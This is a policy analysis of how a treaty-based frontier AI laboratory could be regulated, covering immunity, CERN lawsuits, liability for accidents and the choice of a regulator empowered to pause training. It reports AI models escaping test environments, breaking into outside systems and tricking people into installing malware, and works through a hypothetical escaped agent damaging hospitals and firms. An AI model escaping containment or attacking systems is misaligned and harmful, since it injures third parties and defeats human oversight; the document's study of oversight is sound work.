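Federal agencies can still use their general powers. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Axios reported. The FTC's main powers over corporations cover those that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so an intergovernmental laboratory that sold nothing would probably fall outside them even if it did not claim immunity.

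California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further because it can apply even if a developer has not sold a model. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. In the worked example above, the European laboratory would cross this threshold by using about 70 percent of a year's computing on one model.

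The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, where the EU's law is weakest. Only they face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A consortium could argue that government contributions are not revenue, so it is not a large developer however much it spends.

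Smaller developers above the computing threshold still have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The law does not let the state stop a training run.

It is also unclear how far California's law reaches beyond the state. A laboratory with servers in California would have a much weaker case for ignoring it than one that only had users there. Any immunity the laboratory had under federal law would be a further obstacle for the state's lawyers.

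New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. State laws may therefore not last, so a consortium should not base a thirty-year treaty on either of these.

### Britain, Switzerland and the Council of Europe

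Britain has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators for matters such as medical devices, finance and personal data. Its AI Security Institute has some of the world's most experienced testers of frontier models, but it tests them by agreement with the developers and cannot enter a laboratory against the owner's wishes or halt a training run. A consortium in Britain could use these testers as inspectors, but it would have to grant them those powers itself.

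Switzerland also lacks a general AI law. In February 2025 its government decided to adapt existing legislation where necessary instead of copying the EU's AI Act, and asked for a draft by the end of 2026. The federal data-protection act expressly excludes personal data processed by international organisations that have immunity from jurisdiction in Switzerland. A future AI law may contain a similar exclusion, in which case it would not apply to a treaty laboratory in Geneva at all.

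Both countries have signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and non-European countries can also join the convention. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not bind laboratories directly. The parties report to one another on what they have done, and there is no provision for inspecting laboratories.

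The convention is still useful to a drafter because it handles research better than the AI Act does. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test environment with a working internet connection might well meet that condition. The condition depends on what a test could do to people outside the laboratory, so a regulator would not have to treat an escaped agent as a product.

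The following table assumes that the laboratory is a company with no immunity.

| Place | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mostly excluded; the Commission claims some power after an escape | Unclear for models; some rules for high-risk systems | Evaluation, market restrictions and fines |
| United States, federal | No licence needed; general consumer law | General consumer law | General consumer law |
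| California | Incident reports above 10²⁶ operations; a published framework for large developers | Summaries of risk assessments from large developers | Published information about the model |
| Britain | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing; existing regulators for particular uses |
| Switzerland | No specific AI rules | No specific AI rules | Existing law; the EU's Act if the model is sold there |

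### Reaching the laboratory through others

Regulators who cannot act against the laboratory may be able to act against the companies it deals with, as France could with ITER's contractors. For an AI laboratory, these companies are mainly its customers, the owners of its computers, its chip suppliers and its private partners.

Regulators can reach the laboratory's customers most easily. A German company that built a recruitment tool on the consortium's model would be the provider of a high-risk tool, and would need information from the laboratory about the model's abilities and limits to meet its own duties. If the laboratory refused, the company might have to choose another model, and it could also complain to the Commission. This gives the laboratory a commercial reason to cooperate, but only if it wants private customers. Most of this pressure would not apply to a model made for the member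 governments' own use, or to one that never left the laboratory.

Regulators would find it harder to act through websites that host open models. The AI Act's definition of a distributor refers to AI systems, so a site that only offers model weights for download may not qualify. Taking the weights down also would not remove the copies people had already made.

Cloud companies matter more during training, because they can cut off the computing. They are subject to local courts and cybersecurity rules, but regulators generally lack a law that lets them order a cloud company to stop a customer's run because the model itself is dangerous. Such an order could also conflict with the host's promise not to interfere with the laboratory's property. The founders could authorise such orders in the host-state agreement and require every hosting contract to include the same term. Governments that pay for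 public computing centres could make the term a condition of funding.

Belfield proposes that the owners of large data centres report how customers use them. In one version, an auditor sends random chips a cryptographic puzzle, and a chip that responds too late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn that a chip was in use without seeing what it was computing. This could suit a laboratory worried about spies, because inspectors could check the size of a run without access to the weights.

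Chip suppliers may offer the strongest control, because there are so few. Belfield notes that one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced AI chips, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of controlled nuclear equipment. Governments could allow chip sales only to developers that accept supervision. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to some countries, but mainly for national security, not to enforce safety rules on friendly laboratories.

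A supplier cannot easily take back chips it has already delivered. Refusing the next order might delay a future model by a year, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Control over chips would also concentrate power in the US government, which could use it in a trade dispute as easily as in a safety emergency. The other members of a consortium might therefore prefer a regulator they had chosen themselves.

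Private partners are useful to a regulator because they are subject to ordinary law and often know the model well. The Commission could question a company like Mistral about its own models, and a court could order the company to hand over its own emails. But if a company held a treaty laboratory's training logs, it could argue that an archive clause like the one in CERN's 2004 protocol barred it from releasing them. A drafter should exclude copies held by companies from that clause, at least when a safety regulator asks for them. Otherwise, the laboratory's immunity could also protect its partners.

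## Providing for damage and lawsuits

People injured by a laboratory usually want compensation, while people who fear a disaster want a court to stop the work. CERN has faced both kinds of claim, and Swiss courts upheld its immunity against both.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN started the LHC in September 2008, a few scientists warned that its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. A CERN safety report by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues found no risk from black holes or from strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that critics thought could turn the Earth into more strangelets.

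CERN mainly argued that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions than those in its collider, on Earth and elsewhere, for billions of years. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that certain white dwarf stars are dense enough to trap even fast-moving black holes, and that those stars still exist.

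In the most direct lawsuit, a German woman living in Zürich sued CERN there in June 2008. The court dismissed the case because CERN's treaty with Switzerland gave it immunity, according to *The Black Hole Case*. She also sued the German government, which has a vote on CERN's Council, to make it press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already reached. The German courts refused her an urgent order, and Germany's constitutional court rejected her complaint in February 2010.

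That decision, Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), nevertheless set a demanding standard for governments. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and current science must practically rule out an apocalyptic disaster. If such a disaster remains a serious scientific possibility, a state must stop contributing to the risk. But the complainant had to explain coherently how even a disaster of that size would happen, and some of her proposed mechanisms had no published theory behind them. The judges also held that courts should check whether the government had assessed the risk responsibly, without settling the scientific dispute themselves.

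The court did not decide whether Germany must protect people from an international organisation it belongs to, because her explanation was insufficient. A higher administrative court in Münster rejected her appeal in October 2012, citing CERN's safety reports from 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

Other opponents went to the European Court of Human Rights. That court hears complaints against states, so their case named Austria. The court refused to block the start-up but had not yet considered whether the experiment violated the right to life, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. It gave its refusal in a short email, without reasons.

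Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued CERN and the US agencies that had helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that US environmental law required the agencies to study the project's impact first. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) because the US role in the project was too small for the law to apply. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN.

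On appeal, the Ninth Circuit reached the same result for different reasons in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue. It added that the US government did not control CERN and that the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would not have stopped the collider. Conflict of Laws, a blog on cross-border disputes, found the first ruling disappointing because the judge could dismiss the case on purely domestic grounds. No American court decided whether CERN had to answer the claim.

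Sancho still called the lawsuit a success because it had pressured CERN into a safety study, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*. But the year before he sued, CERN had already set up the group that wrote the 2008 report (Cartlidge, 2010, *Law and the end of the world*).

The member governments of an AI consortium would be easier to sue than the United States was, because each would probably have a vote on the laboratory's council and pay a substantial share of its budget. A plaintiff could also explain the danger more coherently, because models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. A German court might then have to answer the question that the constitutional court left open. It could perhaps order the government to vote for a pause, but it could not compel the laboratory to pause.

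### Whether a judge can weigh a tiny risk of an enormous loss

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, thought courts should hear cases like those brought by opponents of CERN's collider. CERN's agreements with its hosts require it to provide a way to settle private disputes, but Johnson found no sign that any opponent had tried to use it. He doubted they would gain much, since CERN controls the form of any arbitration. He saw more promise in US courts, where in his view CERN had no immunity.

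A US court needs a connection between the defendant and the state where the court sits. Johnson found one in Illinois, where the physics laboratory Fermilab was due to handle about an eighth of the collider's data. He also needed a legal ground for stopping something that had not yet hurt anyone. A 1946 appeal decision offered one. The court had sided with a railway that wanted to stop a coal company from mining in a way that might cause a landslide. A landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but the court would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Even if an Illinois judge had ordered the collider stopped, it is hard to see how anyone could have enforced the order in Geneva.

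The judge would also have had to decide how much weight to give a very unlikely catastrophe. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. This method fails if the end of the world counts as an infinite loss, because the expected loss is then infinite even at a probability of one in a trillion, but zero if the probability is zero. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean either probability.

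Finite numbers help less than one might hope. The American judge Richard Posner had analysed an earlier collider on Long Island, using a loss of $500 trillion for human extinction and a one in 10 million chance of disaster each year. Over ten years, he put the benefits at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (10 × 1/10,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

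On these figures the collider was not worth running. Johnson raised the benefits to $3.0 billion and cut the loss to $180 trillion, guesses he considered equally reasonable, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He then tried $5 million per life, which economists have estimated from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that value, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion, and the expected loss at Posner's probability would be $30 billion, many times the cost of the collider.

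Johnson therefore proposed that judges ask how likely the safety assessment is to be wrong. He drew on the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who pointed out that an expert's probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and in that case the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the overall chance is about one in 10 million. That is a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

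Johnson thought a court could judge the chance of a mistake without understanding the physics by asking how new the theory was, whether the laboratory discouraged dissent, and whether the reviewers had a stake in the result. CERN did badly in his initial assessment. In 1999 physicists had argued that colliders were too weak to make black holes, and by 2003 the argument was that any black holes would evaporate. The 2008 report no longer relied on evaporation alone. All five authors worked at CERN, though one held a permanent post in Moscow. Johnson still thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the machine.

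Physicists gave Cartlidge several replies. John Ellis, who co-wrote the report, did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. Don Lincoln of Fermilab feared that weak arguments would get too much weight at trial if a skilled lawyer presented them. CERN's spokesman said that the report had been peer reviewed and that CERN's scientific-policy committee, which endorsed it, consisted of outsiders. Ellis also called such reviews "a foregone conclusion", which lends some support to Johnson's complaint about bias.

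An AI laboratory should have independent experts assess an experiment before anyone builds it, as the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent proposed. A judge who sees evidence of bias in a report can trust it less, but still won't know how dangerous the work is. Under the German approach, the judge only has to check that the government assessed the risk responsibly, and an independent assessment would make that check much more meaningful. AI needs such an assessment more than the collider did, because the best argument for the collider's safety was that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature, and a laboratory training a new kind of model has no comparable argument.

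### Immunity and the right to a court

People whom a laboratory has already harmed have a stronger legal position. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees access to a court, and in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, the case of the two contract workers at ESA, this right conflicted with ESA's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. They could have gone to ESA's internal appeals board or sought damages from the companies that had supplied them to ESA, so the Court held that the German courts were entitled to respect the immunity.

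This test gives organisations a good reason to set up a fair procedure of their own. In 2009 Belgium's highest court upheld a judgment for a former employee of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal appeals commission was not independent enough.

Later rulings narrowed the test. Relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in 1995 complained to the European Court that Dutch courts had refused to hear their claims against the UN. In 2013 the court held that immunity can be lawful even if the victims have no other way to pursue their claims. The case concerned a peacekeeping mission under the Security Council's authority, so an AI laboratory could not count on the same treatment. In 2017 the Dutch supreme court upheld the European Patent Organisation's immunity against two trade unions. The unions had no tribunal they could use themselves, but their members could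 take individual complaints to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, and the judges considered this enough.

Most of these cases involved staff. A company whose computers were damaged by an escaped model would have no access to a staff tribunal and probably no contract with the laboratory. If the laboratory offered the company no procedure for resolving its claim, a European court would have better reason than usual to set the immunity aside.

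Contractors usually have an arbitration clause. In the 1980s five companies jointly dug the tunnel that now contains the LHC. They claimed an extra 430 million Swiss francs, and in 1991 arbitrators awarded them 45 million. The companies asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, to annul the award, but it held in *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992) that CERN's immunity was absolute, with no exception for commercial matters. The court regarded an organisation's duty to provide for dispute settlement as the counterpart of its immunity.

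The builders at least got a hearing and some money, but they could not appeal, so the choice of arbitrators matters a great deal. CERN's agreement with France also sends private disputes that don't arise from contracts to arbitration. Someone with no contract with CERN could benefit from this, but would first have to get CERN to agree on the arbitrators and procedure.

The United States has moved away from absolute immunity. A 1945 law gives international organisations that the president designates the same immunity as foreign governments. Farmers and fishermen in Gujarat, India, relied on this law when they sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-lending arm, saying that a coal-fired power plant it helped finance had polluted their air and water. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that the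 law refers to the immunity governments have today, which does not cover many commercial activities.

The victory did not get the villagers a trial. Back in the lower courts, the judges found that the case was essentially about how the plant was built and run in India, and therefore not about commercial activity in the United States. An appeal court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022.

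A victim of an AI laboratory in Europe could face the same difficulty, because the careless test would have taken place abroad. In 2017 the same appeal court dismissed a Maryland man's lawsuit against Ethiopia over spyware on his home computer because part of the alleged wrong happened outside the United States. A claimant would have a better chance if the laboratory had sold access to its model from American servers.

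### Who pays

Even a court that hears the claim cannot help much if the organisation has no money. ITER's treaty shows how easily this could happen. Under Article 15 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, ITER must "compensate appropriately" for damage it causes, as far as the relevant law makes it liable, but the same paragraph preserves its immunity.

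ITER pays compensation from its operating budget and any insurance. If these fall short, the members consult each other about increasing the budget, but any increase requires unanimity. The Council must also unanimously approve the details of compensation. One government could therefore block payment to victims in another country. Under the treaty, membership does not make any government liable for what ITER does.

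Space law protects victims much better. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches an object is liable for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong. An international organisation can accept the same duties, as ESA has, if most of its members have joined the convention and the Outer Space Treaty. A country that suffers damage must first claim from ESA. If ESA has not paid the compensation agreed or determined to be due within six months, the country can claim it from those ESA members that are parties to the convention, each of which is liable for the whole sum.

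The claims procedure is slow. Only a government or an international organisation can bring a claim, so a person whose property is damaged by a falling satellite needs their own government's help. If a year of negotiations fails, either side can ask for a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. In the best-known case, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million and received C$3 million in 1981.

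In a 1965 convention published by the Conseil fédéral suisse, CERN's host states, France and Switzerland, declare that they bear no international responsibility for what CERN or its staff do in their official work. The clause binds the two states, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that did not sign it. Germany, for example, could still argue that a host had failed to prevent serious cross-border harm. In letters attached to the convention, CERN promises to insure its civil liability, but the letters set no minimum amount.

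Members generally do not have to pay an organisation's debts either. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation in London that propped up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. Its members included Britain and other wealthy governments, but Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that creditors could not sue them for the debts. The governments later settled for £182.5 million, a fraction of what was owed.

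The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, reached a similar position in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. A state does not become responsible for an organisation's wrongful act just by being a member. It does become responsible if it accepts responsibility towards the injured party or leads that party to rely on its responsibility. It can also be responsible if it knowingly assists the act, directs and controls it, or uses the organisation to get around its own obligations. For example, a government might get around a human-rights treaty by having a laboratory build a surveillance tool that the treaty forbids the government to build itself.

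The articles are not a treaty, and they concern only breaches of international law. A badly designed test that lets a model escape could be negligent under the law of every country it affects without breaching any duty the laboratory owes under international law. If the founders want members to pay for such accidents, they have to include that obligation in the laboratory's treaty.

### One cyber incident in three countries

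Suppose a treaty laboratory has its seat in France, and Poland is another member. During a test, an AI agent reaches the internet and damages the computers of a hospital in Lyon, a logistics company in Gdańsk and a payments company in Nairobi. The hospital loses €40 million, the logistics company €100 million and the payments company €60 million. Kenya is not a member and has no agreement with the laboratory.

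If the founders had only copied CERN's 1955 immunities, French judges would probably refuse to hear the hospital's claim. Polish judges would do the same with the logistics company's claim if Poland had granted similar immunity. Both victims could argue that they had no reasonable alternative to going to court, but arguing this might take years. A Kenyan court might well hear the third claim, but the laboratory's money would be in France, where no one could seize it.

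Founders can adopt a standing waiver, in which the laboratory gives up its immunity in advance for damage to people who have no contract with it. Many intergovernmental organisations already accept such lawsuits over accidents with their vehicles. The laboratory's waiver should let victims collect from its bank accounts and insurance but not seize its model weights, since selling them to pay a debt could give anyone access to a dangerous model.

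The three victims should also not have to prove negligence, because they cannot know how the laboratory ran its test. The space convention's rule for damage on the ground would suit them better, since they would need to show only that the laboratory's model caused the loss. They would need the logs to show this, so the treaty should require the laboratory to produce them in confidence, despite any clause that protects its archives.

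A claims tribunal could then decide all three cases under one set of rules, without separate trials in France, Poland and Kenya. The laboratory should not choose the tribunal's members. The secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could appoint three judges for fixed terms, and the tribunal could order early payments within 60 days so that the hospital could keep treating patients. If the tribunal had not decided a case within a year, the victim could go to an ordinary court. This deadline would stop the laboratory from using the tribunal to delay claims.

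Compulsory insurance would be the first source of compensation. The treaty could require cover of at least €100 million and let victims claim directly from the insurer, which has no immunity. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required many cyber policies to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks. An insurer might try to apply such an exclusion to a model that governments own, so the policy should state that an accident at the laboratory does not count as a state-backed attack.

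Insurance would cover half of the €200 million in this example, and member guarantees could cover the rest. The members might promise up to €400 million on top of the insurance, divided in the same proportions as the budget. A member that pays 20 percent of the budget would then owe €20 million for this incident. Payment should be automatic once the tribunal has ruled, because a council vote like ITER's would let one member delay it. The Paris and Brussels conventions on nuclear liability in Europe have a similar structure. The operator of a nuclear power station normally covers the first €700 million of damage, then the state where the station is located contributes, and then all the participating states do, up to €1.5 billion in total.

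A limit makes the promise easier for finance ministries to accept, but it leaves some losses uncovered. If the same agent had caused €800 million of damage, the €500 million would cover 62.5 percent of each victim's losses. The treaty could pay injured people before companies, and require the members to meet within 30 days to decide whether to add more money. It should also give victims in non-member countries the same rights. Otherwise, the Nairobi company might get nothing while the other two divided the money.

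No fund could compensate for the kind of catastrophe the collider's opponents feared, so people with such fears need a way to have their warnings examined before the work goes ahead. The laboratory could accept warnings from anyone and send independent experts those that include a coherent explanation, which is the minimum the German constitutional court required. The experts would have to publish an answer within 30 days. If they thought a warning was sound, a safety regulator with access to the logs should decide whether to pause a training run, because a claims tribunal would usually learn of a danger only after the damage.

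## Assigning a safety regulator to a consortium's frontier model

A consortium's founders could give the power to pause a training run to one of six bodies: the host state's AI authority, a joint panel of regulators from every country with a site, an independent authority inside the laboratory, the European Commission's AI Office, a government testing institute or a new international agency. None of them could force an unwilling treaty organisation to pause a run today. The founders would have to write that power into the treaty, and in most cases they would also have to strengthen the regulator.

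The regulator needs the legal power to stop work and enough technical skill to know when to use it. It should be independent of the governments that fund the laboratory, and it must have access to the laboratory's secrets. It must also decide within days, and its orders must apply to copies of the weights wherever they are. Regulators of physics laboratories have had little need to act that quickly or to control copies. ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, took almost a year to refuse ITER's request to start assembling its reactor, and there was no risk of the reactor being copied during that time.

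### Where the physics precedents fail

An accelerator's stray radiation stays near the site and ends when the beam stops, but a trained model is still dangerous after the chips are switched off because its weights remain on a disk. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a thief could carry out of the regulator's reach on a portable drive.

A model can also do harm abroad without anyone stealing it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cites reports of AI agents hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. While CERN's regulators can place radiation monitors around the site, an AI regulator would have to watch the laboratory's network connections and check that its test environments are really closed.

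Radiation also has agreed units. A dose of 3 millisieverts means the same in France and Switzerland, and a regulator can check CERN's figure with its own instruments. AI has no agreed unit for most of the risks that matter. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development, and that even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons lack agreed methods. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because its score depends on the tools they give it and how hard they try to draw out its abilities.

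The computing thresholds in AI laws measure how much computation is used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. Belfield defends them as a substitute for measuring risk directly, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it. A regulator can use a threshold to choose which training runs to examine, but not to decide whether to let them continue.

This makes it hard to copy homologation, in which French and Swiss regulators recognise that CERN's rules protect people as well as national law would. Those regulators can compare CERN's rules with detailed radiation law. A Swiss regulator asked to approve an AI laboratory's rules would have no Swiss AI law to compare them with, and the EU's AI Act contains little on training that it could use instead. An AI consortium would need to write its own minimum standard in an annex, listing specific tests and the results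 that require a pause. The regulator should be able to add tests without a new treaty, since the first list will soon be out of date.

Other parts of the precedents transfer well. Whatever the hazard, an operator can prepare a safety file before starting work, consent to inspections in advance and wait at a hold point.

### Comparing the possible regulators

The table shows how each body would probably perform as safety regulator if the founders appointed it and the treaty removed the immunities that would otherwise obstruct its work.

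| Regulator | Power to stop work | Technical skill | Independence from funders | Access to secrets | Speed | Reach over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state's authority | Strong on its own territory | Varies; often thin | Weak if the host is a main funder | Good, but partners may fear copying | Days | The host's territory |
| Joint panel of host regulators | Strong at every site if each host enforces its orders | Better, if the hosts share staff | Moderate | Good, but more people see the secrets | Slow if it needs unanimity | All host states |
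| Internal authority | Only what the council gives it | Best knowledge of the model | Weak | Best | Hours | Copies the laboratory holds |
| AI Office | Strong over release in the EU, doubtful over training | Growing | Moderate; the Commission may back the project | Broad powers on paper | Months so far | The EU market |
| Testing institute | None at present | Strongest among public bodies | Depends on its government | By agreement | Days or weeks | None |
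| International agency | Whatever states agree | Would start from nothing | Potentially the best | Hard to negotiate | Years to create | Potentially the widest |

A host government can act quickly against an ordinary company. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

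This example is encouraging for a consortium because it shows that a host can make a developer withdraw a model without waiting for a treaty body to meet. It is also worrying because the directive was aimed at foreigners, who in a consortium would be co-owners. A host with sole power over safety could use a similar order to keep the model for itself, and its partners would find it hard to prove bad faith if only the host's inspectors had seen the evidence.

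The founders should also check that the regulator exists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the US government and AI companies might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. A consortium that chose an American site then would have accepted a regulator whose powers were still undecided.

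A joint panel makes it harder for one host to abuse a safety order, because inspectors from the other hosts see the same logs. It also fits a laboratory with sites in several countries. But if every host has to agree before the panel can stop a run, the government most eager for the model can block the order, and if any host can stop a run indefinitely, each can use that power to bargain. The rules for stopping work should therefore differ from the rules for approving it.

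An internal authority would notice a problem first. But even if its head had a fixed term and it had the power to pause training, it would still depend on a budget approved by governments that want the model. It is therefore better suited to reporting safety problems than to making the final decision about them.

The AI Office has the strongest existing law behind it, but its record on speed is less encouraging. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers about the escape the company had disclosed in July. A large training run could begin and end in that time. The Centre for Future Generations wrote in 2025 that the office had struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical talent, while Britain's institute had cut through red tape quickly. Europe's founders should leave the office its powers over release and have another body supervise training.

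Testing institutes have the opposite problem, because they can examine a model but cannot stop its release. In June 2026 OpenAI suggested requiring the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan's analysis found that the centre could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The check would therefore depend on the centre having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system like aviation safety regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed evaluation.

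*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give institutes the power they lack. For models above a computing threshold, an international network of institutes would oversee audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would suit a consortium well, because an institute from a country outside it could take part. The network would still need a host state to carry out an order to pause.

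A new international agency could be the most independent option, especially if most of its members did not own the laboratory. Political support for one is growing. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Singapore, joined the Commission in calling for mandatory testing before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also asked UN members to consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds.

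The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. France's absence matters for a European laboratory because France is one of the seven countries behind the European Future AI Initiative. The UN's discussions are also at an early stage. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes a July meeting in Geneva as the first at which all UN members gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. A consortium that wants to train a model in 2028 cannot wait for such an agency, but its treaty can let one take over inspections later.

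If a laboratory has all its sites in one country with a capable regulator, that regulator is probably the best choice, as the host's was for ITER. The other members should have their own observers at its inspections. A laboratory spread over several countries needs a joint regulator, with technical staff borrowed from testing institutes.

### What existing proposals leave open

In one of the fullest plans for outside oversight, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, inspect laboratories and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would also certify national regulatory systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield also discusses an alternative, an International AI Organisation, which would mainly certify countries. Because the Agency would examine individual projects, its work would clearly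 include a consortium's laboratory.

The regulator would probably start with modest powers. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. By 2024 the agency had 178 member states and carried out intrusive inspections.

Belfield also proposes a frontier project owned by the United States, its allies and private companies. The United States would make the main decisions after consulting the others, the computing clusters would be on its territory, and its security agencies would protect them. Licensed companies or public bodies in other member countries might receive the weights. The international agency could oversee the project, the weight transfers and the licence holders, much as the IAEA monitors uranium shipped to power stations.

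This plan handles copies better than most, because someone would keep checking the weights after they left the laboratory. Oversight of the project itself is less clear. The same government would be host, leading funder, chief decision-maker and head of security. Belfield does not give the agency the power to halt the project's training, and its main sanction, withholding chips, would have little force against the project because the countries that design and make the chips would be among those running it.

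Belfield sees a safeguard in joint ownership. The partners would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing it would use, so a secret run would be harder to arrange than in a national project. This helps governments monitor each other, but it does less to protect the public if they all want the model quickly.

Abecassis and colleagues want decisions fast enough to avoid the delays of earlier international projects, and a leadership that runs the laboratory under the members' supervision. Their short memo does not settle safety jurisdiction, including any right of entry or power to stop a run. It also does not specify whether members would license the model, run it centrally or publish it. Each choice would need a different regulator, since an operator can switch off a central service but cannot recall published weights.

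The Centre for Future Generations proposes more internal checks. An internal Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of independent experts outside the executive director's authority, would help draft and enforce the safety framework and advise on whether to enlarge a programme or distribute a model. A separate Mission Alignment Board, protected from management interference, would carry out audits and publish parts of them.

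Both boards would advise a board of government representatives, but neither could stop a training run. The representatives would approve major decisions and operate "without formal external oversight", so the governments that paid for the model would judge whether it was safe enough. The Centre expects these governments to answer to their own citizens, but voters would struggle to judge a decision based on secret test results.

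To help fix this, the founders could use an idea from the Centre, which proposes a plan that lists in advance which capabilities would trigger new checks on the institution. They could make an outside regulator one of those checks, so that a small research laboratory would start with internal boards and accept outside control before its first frontier run. They would have to negotiate the regulator's powers at the beginning, since members would be less willing to do so once they had a nearly finished model.

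The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its draft treaty between the United States and China, which other countries could join. A developer would report any training run above 10²² operations, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. A technical body could then examine the model at set points and pause the run.

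The draft also bans training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest rules apply. This would make it illegal for a consortium to build frontier models, except through any specialised runs that the technical body allowed. A drafter who rejects the ban could still use the draft's methods for checking compliance. Inspectors could read sensitive data inside the secure facility, where the laboratory would log their access. Members could ask for an inspection at short notice, and a government would have five days to answer a question about its compliance.

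*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues for reconsidering an international monopoly, partly because it would need less invasive monitoring than limits on many separate developers, though it might reduce national sovereignty. This argument supports a consortium only if the other frontier developers join it or stop developing frontier models. Belfield imagines reaching that point gradually by selling the best chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the joint project. Until then, the consortium would be competing with other developers, and its regulator would have to resist the same pressure for speed as their regulators.

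### A laboratory in three countries

Suppose a treaty organisation has its seat in the Netherlands, a training centre in Finland and a second data centre in Canada. The Canadian centre stores a backup of the weights and runs finished models for the laboratory's staff. All the training takes place in Finland, because splitting it between the two centres would slow it down. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was distributed. At that rate, a 90-day run would take 153 to 207 days.

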